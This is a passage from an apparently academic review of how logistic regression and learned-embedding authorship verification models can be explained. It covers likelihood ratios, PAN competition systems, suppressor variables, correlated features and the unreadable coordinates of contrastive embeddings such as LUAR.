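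Morrison (2016) showed the problem in *Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* by simulating a population of 1,000 sources for which the right answer can be calculated. The sources could be writers, voices or panes of glass. Their averages are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 2, and measurements from each source vary around that source's average with a standard deviation of about 1. If a questioned measurement exactly matches a suspect whose average is 0, the formula for this population gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. An exact match gives 3.3 for a suspect whose average is 2, and would give 82 for one whose average is 6, which is more extreme than almost any other source's. A model that uses only differences has to give all three matches the same value, because the difference is zero each time.

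The direction of the difference also matters. For the suspect whose average is 2, questioned measurements of 3 and 1 are equally far from the average, but 3 gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3 and 1 gives only 1.5, because measurements of 1 are more common in the population. Morrison found that methods using only differences performed poorly, while some that also accounted for typicality came reasonably close to the true values.

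The case for ignoring typicality is mainly practical. Ghatpande and colleagues note that scholars disagree about it, and they scored their own embedding systems on similarity alone. The alternative they considered needs several texts from each author, and they had only two texts in each comparison.

Logistic regression can account for typicality by adding a product term, *c*ⱼ*x*ⱼ*y*ⱼ, for each feature. With an invented weight of 0.1, this term adds 0.9 for two texts that both score 3, adds nothing for two average texts, and subtracts 0.4 for a text at 2 paired with a text at −2. Using products has a good theoretical basis. For two single measurements from Morrison's population, expressed as z-scores, the logarithm of the true likelihood ratio is approximately 0.51 − 0.89(*x* − *y*)² + 0.44*xy*. A model built only on differences lacks the last term.

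Products make the model harder to read. Each feature now has two weights, which can have opposite signs. If one text scores 3 on passives and the other 1, the difference contributes −0.80 and the product +0.30. Passives also no longer have a single odds ratio, because changing one text's score usually changes both the difference and the product. The reference corpus matters more too, because subtracting one z-score from another cancels the corpus average, while multiplying them does not.

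Products also don't always improve accuracy. When Aggazzotti and Smith added them to their absolute differences, the AUC fell in all six of their test settings, from 0.858 to 0.818 in one and by only 0.002 in another. They suspect overfitting, meaning that the model fitted peculiarities of the training data. Their model had up to 6,000 word, character and tag sequences before they added products, so the result may not hold for a model with a dozen features.

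### Logistic regression systems from 2020 to 2025

Several research groups have built verifiers this way. Their scores are dated, but the systems show how much of the explanation developers actually provide.

Weerasinghe and Greenstadt (2020) described their entry to PAN, a series of public competitions in text forensics, in *Feature Vector Difference based Neural Network and Logistic Regression Models*. They compared pairs of fan fiction texts of about 4,800 tokens each. Their features included character sequences of up to six characters, triples of part-of-speech tags, 179 function words, word lengths and the make-up of noun and verb phrases. Logistic regression trained on 52,590 pairs reached an AUC of 0.939. For a larger set of 275,486 pairs they switched to a small neural network, which reached 0.953. The network had about five times as much training data, so the improvement may have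 little to do with the type of model.

PAN's 2020 test used authors and topics that also appeared in the training data, while its 2021 test used only new ones. Weerasinghe, Singh and Greenstadt (2021), in *Feature Vector Difference based Authorship Verification for Open-World Settings*, went back to logistic regression for both training sets. They cut the character sequences to three characters because they thought the longer ones had reflected topic, and they added triples in which tags replaced everything except function words. To test the model on unseen authors, they kept all authors linked by a chain of pairs on the same side of the split.

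The AUC was 0.967 with the small training set and 0.972 with the large one, despite the harder test. Only the winning entry in the results table of PAN's *Authorship Verification 2021* (2021) has a higher AUC, at 0.987. A weighted sum of differences could therefore do very well on long texts.

Neither paper reports the weights, so readers cannot tell from the papers alone whether the verdicts came mostly from punctuation, grammar or leftover traces of topic. Weerasinghe and Greenstadt left the analysis of features for future work, and the 2021 paper doesn't include such an analysis either. Both teams published their code, so others could retrain the models and inspect the weights.

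Pinzhakova, Yagel and Rabinovits (2021), a team at the University of Copenhagen, entered a system with far fewer inputs, described in *Feature Similarity-based Regression Models for Authorship Verification*. They reduced each family of features, such as word pairs or punctuation marks, to one cosine distance and added absolute differences for single numbers such as average sentence length. A logistic regression on these inputs would have only about a dozen coefficients, but a contribution from "word pairs" wouldn't show which pairs produced it.

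The team compared logistic regression with support vector machines, which look for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes, and random forests, which average the answers of many decision trees. A random forest with 200 trees had the lowest error. The team published scores only for that model, so the size of its advantage is unknown, but they remark that the choice of model mattered less than they had expected. The forest's explanation is less informative than logistic regression's. Its importance score for word pairs, 0.315, has no sign and describes the whole model rather than any one verdict.

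The forest's AUC was 0.986 on its own training data, 0.893 on pairs held back from training and 0.813 in the official test, which used new authors. The last drop is probably misleading, because accuracy hardly changed, from 81.6% on the held-back pairs to 81.3% in the official test. The official AUC and accuracy are both 0.8129, which suggests that the system submitted yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. That lowers the AUC because it discards the ranking among pairs given the same answer.

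van der Bliek did publish scores for all the models compared. The data were tweets from 200 accounts, joined into samples of 20. The features were the 150 most frequent words and word pairs plus five general measures, including average word length and the proportion of punctuation. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine both reached an AUC of 0.84, and XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, reached 0.83. The more complex model brought no benefit here. In an earlier test that used only the most frequent words, samples of five tweets gave an AUC of only about 0.60.

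The thesis also tries to explain a single verdict. The model correctly judges that two samples from one account share an author, with a probability of 0.903, and the thesis prints both samples with words in colour. Green marks words with large negative coefficients, light blue marks punctuation, whose coefficient is also negative, and red marks words with large positive coefficients. But a green *and* that is equally frequent in both samples would carry no penalty, however large its coefficient. The colours also don't show how the features added up to the log-odds of 2.23 that correspond to this probability. A table of each feature's contribution would have shown this with the same model.

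The most obvious link between the two samples, to a human reader, is the use of capitals for whole words, as in *HOPE YOU'RE SHUT DOWN* and *STUCK ON STUPID*. The model could not have used this link, because the program had converted every word to lower case. A reader might well see the capitals in the coloured text and accept the verdict because of them, although they did not affect it.

Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?*, adapted Weerasinghe and Greenstadt's method to student writing, where they thought teachers would need to see the reasons for a verdict. The AUC was 0.680 on essays by Swedish students of English, 0.791 on short answers by Australian students, and 0.828 on a very small set of software engineering reports. The largest coefficients for the essays included one for the character sequence *nur*, which seems to come from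 words such as *nursing* and *nurturing*, and from an essay about a poem with a nurse in it. The team could spot this topic leakage because the coefficient had a readable name, and it would have been much harder to find in a model without named features.

### When the sum is transparent

Aggazzotti and Smith point out that logistic regression can be part of a transparent or an opaque system, depending on its inputs. If the inputs are embedding coordinates, the sum is just as simple, but its terms mean nothing to a reader. For the explanation to work as it does in the four-feature example, the features must be named and few, the weights public, the reference corpus fixed and the prior stated.

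The number of features matters because small contributions add up. If 6,000 features each contribute −0.001, they lower the log-odds by 6, enough to reduce a probability of 0.95 to about 0.05. A report that lists only the ten largest contributions would not show this. For a model with many features, the report should at least give the combined contribution of the features it leaves out.

Recomputing a verdict requires the signed weights and intercept of the model that gave it. Research papers often publish other figures instead. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* measures importance by averaging the absolute value of each coefficient over ten training runs. This is a sensible way to rank features, but nobody could recompute a verdict from these averages, because they omit the signs and combine ten different models.

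Changing the reference corpus changes the differences even if the texts and weights stay the same. If a new corpus had half the standard deviation for passives in the worked example, the difference would rise from 2.0 to 4.0, the contribution would go from −0.80 to −1.60, and the probability would fall from 0.52 to 0.33. Developers therefore need to publish the averages and standard deviations along with the weights, and keep them fixed across cases.

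The prior is perhaps the easiest of these to overlook. A court that hears only "a probability of 0.67" cannot tell that the figure assumes even odds before anyone compared the letters. The expert can avoid this by reporting the likelihood ratio of 2 and leaving the prior to the court.

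## When a coefficient misleads

All four coefficients in the worked example were negative, so every difference between the letters counted against a common author. Coefficients in real models rarely follow such a simple pattern. In *Modelling the Relative Contributions of Stylistic Features in Forensic Authorship Attribution*, Sat, Blake and Pyshkin (2025) fitted a logistic regression to emails from Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001. Some of the model's coefficients make no sense as facts about writers.

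They chose 395 people with 20 to 30 emails each and compared single emails with profiles of the candidate authors. Thirty of their features are measures such as the share of pronouns, dashes or capital letters. For each of these, the model receives the absolute difference between the z-scores of the email and the profile. The last feature is the cosine similarity between the n-grams of the email and the profile, so a higher value means a closer match, unlike for the others. They trained the model with an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties. The table gives some of their coefficients, with odds ratios calculated from them.

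| Input | Coefficient | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram similarity | +1.56 | 4.76 |
| Difference in function words | +0.69 | 1.99 |
| Difference in verbs | +0.35 | 1.42 |
| Difference in dots | +0.17 | 1.19 |
| Difference in determiners | −0.42 | 0.66 |
| Difference in all punctuation | −0.47 | 0.63 |
| Difference in pronouns | −0.65 | 0.52 |

Taken literally, the second row means that the odds of a match double for each standard deviation that an email's rate of function words differs from the author's usual rate. Seven of the 28 differences with published coefficients have a positive sign like this.

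### Reading the odd signs

That reading assumes that all the other differences stay the same. They rarely do for function words, because most function words are pronouns, determiners, auxiliaries or conjunctions, which have their own inputs in the model. If an email differs from the profile by one unit on function words, pronouns and determiners, the contributions sum to 0.69 − 0.65 − 0.42 = −0.38, which counts against a match, as expected. Dots are likewise included in the input for all punctuation, and a one-unit difference on both gives 0.17 − 0.47 = −0.30. The positive coefficients may therefore partly offset a penalty that the model would otherwise apply twice.

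This explanation works less well for verbs, because auxiliaries have their own input and little else in the model overlaps with the other verbs. The sign could be due to chance or to one of the effects described below. Checking would require margins of error, which the coefficient table doesn't give, and the correlations between features. Sat and colleagues have published their code, so others could check.

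The positive coefficient on the difference does not show that a person's own emails differ more from that person's usual rate of function words than other people's emails do. It also doesn't show that function words are good evidence of authorship, although Sat and colleagues say their results support earlier work on the value of function words. Someone would have to test function words separately to establish that.

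### Nearly everything came from one input

The test measured attribution rather than verification, because the model scored each email against five candidates and chose the one with the highest score. It was right 89.9% of the time with all the features, 90.8% with n-gram similarity alone, and about 91.5% with n-gram similarity plus its interactions with nine other features. These figures fit 107, 108 and 109 correct answers out of 119, the size of test set that five such authors would provide, so each improvement may be a single email. The last model's accuracy fell to 80% with ten candidates, and it was 79% on 24 threatening messages by three writers.

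The thirty stylistic features make the model look explainable, but they added nothing measurable to the n-gram similarity, which is the hardest feature to explain. The similarity combines a product for every n-gram the two texts share, and a single coefficient of 1.56 covers all of them. An expert who reports only this coefficient can tell a court that the wording was similar, but not which wording. The shared wording might be a habit of phrasing, or it might be a signature line or a project name.

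This can be fixed because the similarity is a sum. Dividing each product by the lengths of the two texts' vectors and multiplying by 1.56 gives each n-gram's contribution, apart from a constant if the similarity was first converted to a z-score. The explanation then has one term for each shared n-gram, which brings back the problem that a single similarity score was meant to avoid.

### A large weight on an uninformative feature

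A feature can have a large coefficient even if it contains no information about authorship. Suppose two texts differ in their comma rates partly because different people wrote them and partly because one is a letter and the other a report. Call the first part *s*, for signal, and the second *n*, for noise, so that the comma difference is *x*₁ = *s* + *n*. A second feature, the difference in how often the texts use digits, depends only on the kind of text, so *x*₂ = *n*. Subtracting *x*₂ from *x*₁ leaves exactly *s*, so the best weights are 1 and −1. The digit feature gets a coefficient as large as the comma feature's, although it is unrelated to who wrote either text.

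For example, if one person wrote both the letter and the report, *s* might be 0 and *n* might be 2, so the comma and digit differences are both 2. If two people wrote two letters, *s* might be 2 and *n* might be 0, so the comma difference is 2 and the digit difference is 0. The comma difference is the same for both pairs, so it can't distinguish them, and the digit difference alone is no use for identifying authors. But subtracting the digit difference from the comma difference gives 0 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

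In a verification model, the log-odds fall as *s* rises, so the signs are reversed and digits get a *positive* coefficient. This makes sense within the calculation, because a gap in commas is weaker evidence of different authors when the texts are of different kinds. But a juror who saw "difference in digits: +2" in a list of contributions would probably take different use of digits as evidence of a common author.

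Statisticians call a feature like this a suppressor variable. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) used the same two equations to warn researchers who read brain activity from a classifier's weights. They point out that a surgeon who relied on such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

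In their second example, the uninformative feature gets twice the weight of the informative one. The averages of the two classes differ only on the first feature, which has a correlation of 0.83 with the right answer, while the second has a correlation of 0.04. Because noise affects both features, the best linear classifier combines them with weights in the ratio 1 to 2, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the right answer. Both weights are positive, so an unexpected sign is not a reliable way to spot a suppressor.

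Penalising large weights doesn't solve the problem. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 features each and fitted logistic regression with no penalty, with an L1 penalty and with an L2 penalty. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern of the signal was 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76 respectively. All three kinds of model gave large weights to a group of features that contained only noise. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

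Their remedy is to calculate the covariance between each feature and the model's output. In the comma example, the output *s* is unrelated to the digit difference *n*, so the covariance for digits is zero. In the simulations, the patterns recovered this way correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99, whichever penalty the model had used. An authorship laboratory could calculate these covariances over a large set of reference pairs to see which differences tend to accompany a low score. The covariances could not replace the coefficients in a table of contributions, because they don't add up to the log-odds.

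*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) shows mathematically that several popular explanation methods share the problem. These include LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, and the usual form of SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. For a linear model, both largely reproduce the weights, so they also credit the suppressor.

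How much this matters depends on the explanation's purpose. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine (2022)* treats a linear model's weights as undoubtedly faithful to its predictions, provided the features are on the same scale. That is correct about the arithmetic, since the digit term did add 2 to the log-odds. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, reply that people want explanations for other purposes, such as judging whether a model relies on sensible evidence, and that weights cannot serve those purposes without knowledge of how the features depend on each other. They also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature when the model's output is unrelated to that feature, as in the comma example.

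An expert can truthfully tell a court that digits contributed +2, but should add that the figure is a correction to the comma evidence. The examples of suppression come from simulations and brain recordings, so they show that it can happen but not how common it is in stylometry. Features that partly reflect genre could plausibly cause it there.

### Correlated features and interchangeable models

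Suppression requires a feature that is uninformative by itself. A more common problem occurs when two informative features measure nearly the same thing, such as commas per word and commas per sentence. Suppose two texts differ by 2 on both features, and the features should together contribute −2 to the score. Weights of −1 and 0 give this total, and so do 0 and −1, −0.5 and −0.5, or −3 and +2. If the differences on the two features were always equal, all four models would give the same verdict on every pair of texts.

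The penalty then determines which model training produces. The L2 penalty favours an equal split, because 0.5² + 0.5² is less than 1². The L1 penalty is the same for the first three solutions, so tiny accidents in the data may give all the weight to one feature. If that feature is commas per word, a table of contributions would show zero for commas per sentence. A reader might conclude that this habit did not match the pattern in the rest of the evidence, when its weight is zero only because the model already uses commas per word.

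Developers can remove some of the overlap before training. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, whose model distinguishes AI text from human text, began with 26 candidate features and kept 14. It excluded features that had a correlation above 0.9 with another feature or a variance inflation factor above 10. The variance inflation factor is 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of a feature's variation that the other features can predict, so a value of 10 means they predict 90% of it. Even then, only 10 of the 14 coefficients kept the same sign when the researchers left out each language model and each type of text in turn. The coefficients that changed sign belonged mostly to minor features, including several measures of readability and sentence structure.

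Models with different inputs can also lead to different explanations of the same conclusion. The three Enron models are about equally accurate, but in the first a difference in function words doubles the odds of a match, while the other two don't include function words. If experts for opposing sides each used one of these models, they might agree that the defendant wrote an email but explain why differently. Each explanation would be faithful to the model it came from. The difference would show that a model's coefficients describe one of many workable ways to do the calculation, and that we can learn little about the writer from the choice between them.

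The interaction model is even harder to interpret. N-gram similarity has a coefficient of 2.03, but each interaction reduces its effect as the stylistic differences grow. If an email differs from the profile by one unit on all nine interacting features, the effective coefficient is 1.24. It seems sensible that shared wording counts for less when the style is different. But the meaning of each interaction depends on where zero falls on the similarity scale. If the scale is a z-score, an email with below-average similarity has a negative value. Multiplying that value by the pronoun interaction of −0.19 gives a positive contribution, so a difference in pronouns would count in favour of a match. With raw cosines, which can't be negative for n-gram frequencies, the difference would always count against a match.

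Moving a feature's zero point doesn't change any verdict if we adjust the other coefficients to compensate. It only moves part of the interaction into a separate coefficient for pronouns. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA (2019)* reports that simply inspecting models with interactions can lead to contradictory conclusions on real data, and proposes a standard, unique way to divide the effects.

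### Coefficient size and permutation importance

Another measure of how much a feature matters is permutation importance, which is how far accuracy falls when the feature's values are shuffled among the texts. A rare feature can have a large coefficient but little permutation importance. Suppose a model has a coefficient of −2 for emojis, but only one pair in 500 differs in emojis. Shuffling the emoji values would hardly affect overall accuracy, even though emojis might decide the verdict for that one pair.

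A feature's coefficient and its permutation importance can also differ when features carry overlapping information. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* measures permutation importance by shuffling a feature in the training data and then retraining the model. If another feature carries the same information, the retrained model can use that one instead, and accuracy barely drops. Several features had fairly large coefficients but much lower permutation importance. Word count was among the five most important features, yet removing both word count and sentence count and retraining reduced accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Without retraining, the same features might look much more important, because the original model would still depend on the information that shuffling destroyed. Reports of permutation importance therefore need to state whether the model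 was retrained.

Neither version identifies suppressors. In the comma example, shuffling the digits would make the model subtract the wrong noise from each comma difference, so accuracy would fall. Digits would look important, and they are important to that model, but on their own they provide no evidence about authorship.

### Lipton's objection

These problems exist even with two features, and real systems may have thousands. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) questions the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. An earlier and plainer version of the argument, *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015), argues that a verbal summary of the largest contributions may give a reasonable picture of a small model, but no short summary can do this for a model whose evidence is spread across a million features. A large enough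 linear model may be no easier to follow than a compact neural network.

The objection applies to many of the verifiers described above. Reading all the coefficients of a model with 6,000 features, at five seconds each, would take more than eight hours, and the reader would still not know how the features overlap. Some of the features would also be fragments such as *nur*, and the reader would have to work out separately what they mean in a given text.

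Still, an expert can correct one term of a very large linear model, as with the passives in the worked example, without following the rest. In a neural network, the effect of changing one word generally depends on the rest of the text, so there is no separate term to correct. Linear models keep this advantage for people who want to contest a verdict, even though Lipton's objection seems right about whether people can *understand* a very large one.

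### Grouping, resampling and testing one feature at a time

Because contributions add up, an expert can shorten a long list by grouping features and reporting totals for pronouns, punctuation or sentence structure. These totals still sum exactly to the log-odds. Grouping also helps when features overlap. In the example with two comma measures, the individual contributions changed from model to model, but their total was always −2. In the Enron model, a one-unit difference on each of function words, pronouns, determiners, auxiliaries, particles and both kinds of conjunction gives a total of −0.94, so the puzzling +0.69 becomes part of a group that counts against a match.

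However, features that overlap have to be in the same group. If commas and digits overlap but are in different groups, and one acts as a suppressor for the other, both groups' totals will be misleading. An expert could also choose groups that hide an awkward contribution, so the other side should be able to see the full list of contributions.

Bootstrapping shows how much the coefficients depend on the particular training data. The developer draws a new training set at random from the old one, allowing repeats, and refits the model. After doing this perhaps 1,000 times, the developer reports the range containing the middle 95% of each coefficient's values. If the range for verbs ran from −0.2 to +0.9, nobody should interpret a coefficient of +0.35, because even its sign could change with a different training sample.

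For authorship data, the developer should resample authors instead of pairs. Sat and colleagues compared each email with every candidate, so one unusual email could affect hundreds of pairs. Treating these pairs as independent would make the range far too narrow. A narrow range also does not rule out suppression, since the misleading weights in the simulations by Haufe and colleagues were very stable.

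Testing each feature alone avoids both suppression and shared weight, because the model has no other features to correct for or share weight with. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *From Genes to Tokens*, borrowed this approach from genome-wide association studies, in which geneticists test very large numbers of genetic variants one by one for a link with a trait such as a disease. They treated words as genes and authorship as the trait. Each of their three collections, in English, German and Russian, contained 75 works, three per author, which they cut into chunks of 10,000 words. They fitted a separate logistic regression for each of the 5,000 most frequent words (counting all forms of a word together), using the word's z-score to predict whether a chunk was by a given author.

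At the usual significance level of 0.05, about 250 of 5,000 irrelevant words would pass by chance. Pronin and Kazartsev used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, so a word needed a p-value of 0.00001 or less. For H. G. Wells, 221 words passed, including *empire*, *tremendous* and *anyhow*. When they assigned the authors' names at random, far fewer words passed.

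A positive coefficient for *anyhow* means that the word is more common in Wells's chunks than in the others, but not necessarily that it is a habit of his. The coefficient for *empire* may reflect the subjects of three particular books, and many chunks from one book are not independent evidence about its author. Pronin and Kazartsev have not yet controlled for genre or period, and they suggest adding both to the regressions, much as geneticists adjust for age and sex.

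Separate tests also don't explain a verdict on a disputed text, because the verdict would come from the full model rather than from 221 regressions with one word each. They are most useful when compared with the full model's coefficients. If a difference in function words counted against a match when tested alone but in favour of one in the full Enron model, the reversal would point to overlap or suppression. If it counted in favour both times, something about the emails or the profiles would be odd, and the developer should check them before explaining anything to a court.

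## How a learned embedding is made and where readability is lost

Even the puzzling coefficients in the Enron and student-essay models had names that a reader could investigate, but the coordinates of a learned embedding do not. LUAR, the neural model whose uncalibrated cosine scores were mentioned earlier, is convenient to follow because Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) described each step in *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* and published the code. They note that a neural network saves developers from designing features, but that the features it learns "are not explicitly identified".

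### From tokens to one vector

LUAR first splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words). During training, it takes excerpts of 32 consecutive tokens and combines up to 16 excerpts by the same author into one sample. The input is still readable at this stage because each token corresponds to a place in the text.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, then gives each token a vector of 768 numbers and revises these vectors in a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from the other tokens in the excerpt. Each token still has one vector, but the vector for *when* now also depends on the clause that follows it, and perhaps on a comma ten words earlier.

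The next step, pooling, averages the token vectors, which reduces 32 × 768 = 24,576 numbers to 768. Suppose each vector had two coordinates and an excerpt had two tokens, with vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5). It would be the same if the tokens changed places, if there were fifty of each, or if both had the vector (0.5, 0.5). So the average alone doesn't show which tokens mattered, how many there were, or what order they came in.

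Word order can influence the score because it affects the token vectors in the earlier layers, before they are averaged, although nobody can read from the average what that influence was. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, argue that averaging makes two passages indistinguishable if they contain the same function words in a different order, but this is true only of the averaging step itself.

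LUAR then combines the excerpts by applying another round of attention and keeping only the highest value of each coordinate across them. A coordinate that reaches 0.9 in one excerpt out of 16 gives the same result as one that is 0.9 in all of them, so this step discards how many excerpts had the high value. A final layer turns the 768 numbers into 512, each a weighted sum of all 768. The similarity score is the cosine of two such vectors.

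A learned embedding also has no visible reference population. An expert can recalculate Gram2Vec's z-scores against a different reference corpus, but LUAR has no table of averages to replace. What it treats as unusual is implicit in its weights, which Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues trained on comments by a million Reddit users, so changing the population means retraining the network. The training population can greatly affect accuracy. When the researchers searched for the writer of a set of Reddit comments, the version trained on Reddit put the right person among its top eight candidates 66% of the time, compared with 24% for the version trained on Amazon reviews.

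### What contrastive training rewards

LUAR learns by contrastive training, which raises the similarity of texts by the same author and lowers that of texts by different authors. Each batch contains 256 samples, two from each of 128 authors, so every sample has one match and 254 non-matches. The penalty for a sample is

−ln [ *e*^(*s*₊/τ) / (*e*^(*s*₊/τ) + Σ *e*^(*s*₋/τ)) ]

where *s*₊ is its cosine with the match, the sum covers its cosines *s*₋ with the non-matches, and τ is a constant called the temperature, which is 0.01 in LUAR.

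Such a low temperature magnifies small differences. If the match has a cosine of 0.60, the closest non-match has 0.55 and the others are much lower, the fraction is 0.993 and the penalty is only 0.007. If the closest non-match has a cosine of 0.62, the fraction falls to 0.12 and the penalty rises to 2.1. Nearly all of the correction comes from that one non-match, because the others add almost nothing to the sum.

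Kirby (2026), in *Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification*, compares this to solving many small attribution problems, in which the network has to pick the right text out of the batch. Anything that helps it do so lowers the penalty, and the formula has no term for style. If only one author in the batch writes about gardening, and always does, that topic is as useful for picking out the author's text as frequent use of semicolons would be.

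Training on texts by people who write about many subjects makes this shortcut less useful, but doesn't remove it. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023), a study of the same type of model, warns that the features an author keeps from text to text may not all be stylistic.

### Training on people in the same conversation

Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tried to design training so that topic wouldn't help identify the writer. They started from RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, and trained it on 210,000 sets of three Reddit comments. Each set had an anchor comment, another comment by the same person, and a comment by somebody else from the same conversation as the anchor. In their example, the two people discuss open relationships, but the first person's other comment doesn't mention relationships, so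 a network that matched comments by subject would choose the wrong person.

The penalty here depends on cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity. It is zero when the other person's comment is at least 0.5 farther from the anchor than the same person's comment is. If the other person's comment is 0.6 from the anchor and the same person's is 0.3, the gap is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.2.

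A network trained with other people's comments drawn at random had an AUC of 0.77 on random pairs, but only 0.58 when the different-author pairs came from the same conversation. The network trained on shared conversations scored 0.71 and 0.69 on the same two tests. It did worse on random pairs, presumably because it relied less on topic. Wegmann and colleagues point out that some content still helps. If one comment in a conversation mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", they probably come from different people.

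To find out what the network had learned, the researchers sorted 14,756 comments into seven groups by their embeddings and read a few hundred from each. In one group, 97% of comments had no final punctuation mark. In another, 90% used a particular apostrophe character that was almost absent elsewhere, which may reflect the writer's phone or keyboard more than their style. A third group contained two thirds of all the comments that used *i* for *I*. The researchers had to read the comments to find these patterns, because the coordinates did not show them. They note that letter-level patterns are the easiest to spot, so the network may use others that they missed.

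Training of this kind can make a network's embeddings capture named linguistic features less well. In *STEB*, Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026) scored 40 models on how well their embeddings captured linguistic features. The embedding by Wegmann and colleagues scored 66, while a base RoBERTa model without style training scored 78.

### What newer encoders change

Encoders, the networks that turn texts into vectors, have become much larger since then, and most of the changes have not made them more readable. Kirby's best model reads up to 4,096 tokens of a story at once and gives each token a vector of 1,024 numbers. It correctly classified 98.4% of the pairs in PAN's 2021 test. Pooling now reduces up to about 4.2 million numbers to 1,024, so a reader would have to divide the credit among far more tokens.

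Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, used large language models with up to 12 billion parameters as encoders. For each of 197,559 authors, they trained on the two documents that were least alike in content, and they filled each batch with documents to which the model already gave similar vectors. A second model then reads the disputed text together with each leading candidate and returns a score. This second model never produces a separate vector for each text, so there are not even coordinates to compare.

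Man, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*, first trained their system on 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors, then used separate encoders for style and content. The system also writes an explanation of each comparison, which it learned to do from explanations by another language model, QwQ-32B. That model had been given pairs of texts and the right answers, so its explanations described the texts, not how the encoder had compared them.

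LUAR uses only the transformer's last layer. *Layered Insights* (2025) describes *Multi-LUAR*, which makes separate embeddings from several layers. This could show which layers produced a match, but not which writing habit did.

Late interaction, which Kulumba and colleagues compare with averaging, restores some of the link to the text that averaging removes. It keeps all the token vectors, matches each token in the first text to the closest token in the second, and adds up the cosines. An expert could list these pairs and show a court where each part of the score came from. But the cosine between two tokens is a sum of 768 unnamed products, so the list could show that *but* in one letter matched *though* in the other without showing why.

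*Consistent yet Contextual* (Yadav, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) changes the step after the encoder. Most systems compare a new text with an author's nearest known text or with the average of all the author's known texts. This paper instead describes each author as a mixture of one to seven styles, fitted to that author's embeddings, and 79% of its author models had at least two. This makes the comparison fairer to someone who writes differently in emails and in reviews. But each style is a region of the embedding space, so an expert would still need to read the texts in that region to name it.

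### Why a single coordinate has no meaning

A cosine can be split into a product for each coordinate, as with Gram2Vec, but these products may not explain it. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, and their cosine is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The first coordinate appears to account for all of it.

Rotating both vectors 45 degrees anticlockwise turns them into about (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.14, 0.99). The angle between them hasn't changed, so the cosine is still 0.6, but the products of their coordinates are now −0.1 and 0.7. The first coordinate now counts against a match, and the second contributes more than the total score.

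Contrastive training does not favor one rotation of an embedding over another. Its penalty depends only on the cosines between vectors, and *Word Embeddings* (2020) explains that rotation leaves every cosine unchanged. Training the same word-vector method repeatedly on the same texts produced spaces with different, random orientations. Rotating the weights of LUAR's final layer would likewise produce a model with 512 different coordinates that gives exactly the same score for every pair of texts.

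Rotating Gram2Vec's vectors would also leave every cosine unchanged, but it would make the axes harder to interpret. Each original axis is the rate of something a reader can count, while a rotated axis would mix commas, passives and all the other features. Learned embeddings have no original axes that correspond to countable features in this way.

The axes that training produces may not be completely arbitrary. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, shows that Adam, a common training algorithm, is sensitive to the choice of axes because it adjusts its step size separately for each coordinate. Two copies of a transformer that differed only by an internal rotation, and so began with identical outputs, diverged at the first training step. A few axes might therefore line up with something recognisable, but someone would have to find out what by experiment.

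### Logistic regression on top of an embedding

Developers can add logistic regression to an embedding in two ways. One is to give every coordinate its own weight, as the earlier models did with features. Suppose the intercept is 2, the weights are −3 and −1, and the inputs are the absolute differences between the two example vectors, 0.4 and 0.8. The log-odds are 2 − 1.2 − 0.8 = 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

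An opposing expert could recount the passives in the earlier example, but has nothing in the letters to recount for the first contribution, −1.2. Absolute differences also depend on the orientation. After the rotation they are 0.85 and 0.28, and the same weights give a probability of 0.30, although the cosine does not change.

Retraining on the rotated vectors would produce new weights, but they would be no easier to interpret. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) points out that a model's predictions can stay the same when its coordinates change, as long as its coefficients change to match. A coefficient that is large in one model may therefore be small in an equivalent model.

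The other way is to use logistic regression only to calibrate the cosine, as Kirby did. With invented values of α = −6 and β = 10 in the calibration formula given earlier, α + β*x*, a cosine of 0.6 gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Each increase of 0.1 in the cosine multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, so a cosine of 0.8 gives a ratio of about 7.4.

Both α and β are easy to understand, and an expert can say which known pairs they came from. They show how strong a cosine of 0.8 is as evidence, but not why the two texts scored 0.8. One pair might get that score because both texts omit apostrophes, and another because both stories are about rats. The formula would give both pairs the same likelihood ratio.

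Verification by cosine similarity assumes that a given score means the same thing for every pair of texts, which a search for the most similar text does not require. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 47 neural models on both tasks. The best model for search had an equal error rate of 15.7% on verification, about twice the 7.6% of the best verifier.

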